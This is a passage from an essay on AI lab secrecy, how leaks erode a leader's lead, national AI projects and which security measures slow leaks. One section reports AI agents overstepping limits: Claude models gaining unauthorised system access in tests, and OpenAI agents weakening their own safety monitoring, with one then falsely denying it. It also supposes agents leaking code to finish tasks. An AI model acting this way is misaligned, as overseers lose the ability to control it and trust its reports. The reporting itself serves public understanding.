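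A laboratory can also keep a model for itself indefinitely. Anthropic has an internal model, Model 2, that it doesn't plan to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. He suggests that Anthropic may be withholding the model because it is too specialised to sell, because it is too dangerous, or because Anthropic worries about speeding up its rivals. An unreleased model could help its owner's research without giving competitors any answers to train on.

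News of a model can still leak before the model is released. A draft post about Mythos leaked before Anthropic announced it, according to eWeek's *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises ‘Unprecedented’ Security Concerns*. The post said that a new tier of model scored "dramatically higher" than Claude Opus 4.6 on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. Rivals learned that such a jump was possible, but not how to achieve it.

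### Would AI workers keep secrets better?

Bostrom expected that a project staffed by AI could grow without leaking more, because its workers would not take bribes or leave for a competitor. AI agents in 2026 do not leave their jobs, but they sometimes go beyond what their developers intended.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, and Anthropic didn't notice the earliest incident for about three months. Britain's AI Security Institute reported a separate case, in which it had given the model internet access on purpose. In all these tests the models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking.

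In October, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One of the agents then falsely denied what it had done.

None of these agents sold a secret to a rival, and Anthropic's incidents happened under unusual conditions. The OpenAI cases matter more for secrecy, because a laboratory depends on monitoring to notice leaks. An agent might also cause a leak without being disloyal, for example by copying confidential code to an outside service because that is the quickest way to finish a task.

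Agents that rarely leak can still cause many leaks if they do enough work. If an agent leaks something once in every million tasks, and a company's agents perform ten million tasks a day, the company will average ten leaks a day. Most would probably be trivial, and software can check what agents send far more closely than an employer can check what its staff say outside work. Bostrom may therefore be right that AI workers would leak less than people do, but nobody has yet built the workers he was describing. For now, people still direct the research, so laboratories risk leaks from both their staff and their agents.

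### What secrecy costs

Lost revenue is the most obvious cost, though outsiders can't easily measure it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, but says it doesn't always. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the November decisions. This suggests that investors didn't expect the decisions to be expensive, but a one-day rise is weak evidence because they may have been reacting to something else.

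Slower research may hurt the leader more. In the simple equation for the gap, the leader advances 1 unit a month and leaks close 10 percent of the gap each month. The table shows how far the leak rate would have to fall to keep the gap the same if strict compartments slowed the leader to 0.8 units a month.

| Follower's own research, in units a month | Gap before the new measures | Cut in the leak rate needed to keep it |
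|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 40% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 100% |

A Chinese developer that is short of compute resembles the followers near the top of the table, while another American laboratory resembles those near the bottom. Strict secrecy could therefore lengthen an American laboratory's lead over Chinese developers but let an American rival overtake it. If every American laboratory accepted the same restrictions, none would lose ground to the others, which would explain why Anthropic recommends level 4 to the industry but will not commit to it alone.

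Secrecy also makes it harder to hire and keep researchers. The Financial Times reported that DeepMind's stricter review of papers had contributed to some departures. Scott Stern (2004) compared the job offers that individual biologists received and found that employers who let them publish could pay them less. A laboratory that forbids publication may therefore have to pay higher salaries, which the richest companies can afford more easily than a start-up.

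Vetting can drive out people a laboratory needs. Harris and Harris say that a large share of the researchers at leading American laboratories are Chinese nationals, and they treat this as a security risk. But excluding those researchers would slow the laboratories and might send some of the researchers to competitors. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes the case of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born aerospace engineer whom the United States deported during the Cold War over unproven allegations of spying. He went on to build missile systems for China.

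The effect on safety is harder to judge. Bostrom argues that a longer lead would give the leader time for safety work and let it accept safety measures that make its AI less effective, such as using a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. If everyone has the same algorithms, more developers will be close to the frontier, and at least one of them may be willing to skip such measures.

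But secrecy also keeps out people who could find mistakes. Bostrom thinks developers can deceive themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because they get less objective feedback on safety. Outside researchers may be less prone to the developers' groupthink, and more of them may be working for the public good.

He therefore prefers to treat different kinds of openness separately. He thinks sharing safety techniques is "unambiguously good" if it doesn't reveal too much else, and he generally welcomes openness about a project's goals and governance. He is more doubtful about scientific ideas and source code. A project could publish these at first and stop once advanced AI was close, but if it is free to stop, its early openness is not a credible promise to share the benefits.

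Safety techniques and capability techniques can be hard to separate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Safety researchers helped develop the method, and it also made language models far more useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite it as an idea that, if stolen, would have helped the thief with every later model. A laboratory that had kept it secret might have kept its lead longer, but its rivals' models would have been harder to control. Amodei's strategy relies on such sharing, because he wants other companies to adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes.

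One reader of *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* asked how a leader would know it was ahead if every project kept its progress secret. The leader might cautiously assume that its rivals were level and spend as little time as possible on safety. But in a model by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, the danger is greatest when competitors are hostile, the leader's lead is small and each side knows how the others are doing. So it isn't clear whether more secrecy about progress would make a race safer. Secrecy may also be hard to reverse, since the historian Alex Wellerstein found that controls on nuclear knowledge tended to outlast their original purpose.

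### A secured government project

Harris and Harris don't think private laboratories can protect themselves against China. After interviewing more than 100 specialists, they described how the United States could run a national project to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China had already recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AI as capable as people.

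Their project would need a new data centre with security built in from the start. It would work with intelligence agencies to disrupt similar projects abroad. It would also need a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons, so that no individual or small group could use the system unchecked. Harris and Harris admit all this would be expensive, disruptive and politically difficult. American data centres depend on Chinese components that would take years to replace, and Taiwan makes most of the chips. Harris and Harris also recommend security measures that the government could take immediately, whether or not it starts a national project.

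They argue that theft could do the most damage late in development, because China could wait until an American laboratory was close to superintelligence, copy what it needed and then sabotage the laboratory. This resembles Bostrom's timing problem, in which a leak does the most harm near the crossover to self-improvement. Security that takes years to build would have to be ready before anyone knew exactly when that point would come.

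A former OpenAI researcher, whom Harris and Harris quote in a footnote, disputes their view that the laboratories underestimate foreign spies. He guesses that OpenAI's leaders know about the danger but don't care, because they expect only mild punishment for bad security and would lose far more by falling behind. If he is right, the government could change their behaviour by holding every laboratory to a security standard, without taking over the research.

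Other critics think a national project would provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that if the United States sought a permanent advantage, rivals would probably try to sabotage the project. A huge secret data centre would also be an obvious target. Bostrom's concerns about closed development apply here too, since fewer outsiders could check the project's safety work and a small group might end up controlling the result.

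A national project could probably protect model weights better than any company does. Ideas would be harder to protect, because the project would need many of the researchers those companies employ, and spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its compartmentalization and wartime discipline. Merging the American laboratories would stop leaks between them, but it would also remove the nearest competitors that could restrain the leader.

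### Which measures would slow leaks most

Nobody knows how much each route contributes to the leak rate. Suppose a follower does half as much research as the leader and closes 10 percent of the gap each month through leaks. Of those 10 percentage points, 4 come from staff and conversations, 3 from products and the answers they give, 2 from theft and 1 from papers. The lead then settles at 5 months. Stopping leaks through papers would add about half a month, while stopping leaks through products and their answers would add about two months.

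Each measure adds more to the lead when the other routes are already closed. If the laboratory had already stopped theft and leaks through staff, the lead would be 12.5 months, and stopping leaks through papers would add another four months. A laboratory that guards its weights closely but lets everyone discuss its methods at conferences therefore gains little from guarding the weights, at least against steady leaks.

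Restricting knowledge of a few crucial methods to small groups would probably slow leaks more than any other measure a laboratory can take alone, because people carry ideas easily and the law does little to stop them. It would also slow research much less than restricting everything. Delaying release is probably the next most effective measure, because it completely prevents distillation while it lasts, but the laboratory loses sales. Detecting bulk extraction is less expensive but also less effective. Protecting weights better might barely change the average leak rate, but it could prevent a single theft that would wipe out the whole lead. Broad vetting by nationality has the weakest case, because it is fairly certain to lose the laboratory talent and might not reduce spying.

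A laboratory could test some of these guesses. It could record when it discovers each method and when rivals first show signs of using it, which is easier when the rivals publish their designs, as many Chinese developers do. Because some rivals will make the same discoveries independently, the laboratory could take a set of similar new methods, restrict a random half to small groups, and see which half reaches rivals sooner. If the restricted methods spread just as fast, the compartments are not worth the trouble. RAND's level 4 also includes "canary traps", in which a company plants false information to trace a leak. If each team gets a slightly different version, the version that turns up elsewhere shows which team the leak came from.

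Outsiders will find it harder to tell how far ahead Anthropic is. If its pause on releases lasts, Chinese models may seem to catch up with its public models even while its real lead grows. Distillers can also turn to other American companies that still sell their best models. To measure Anthropic's lead, an independent observer would have to compare the followers' models with those Anthropic hasn't released. The evaluators now working inside the company may be the only outsiders who could do this. Amodei wants them to have access much like an employee's.
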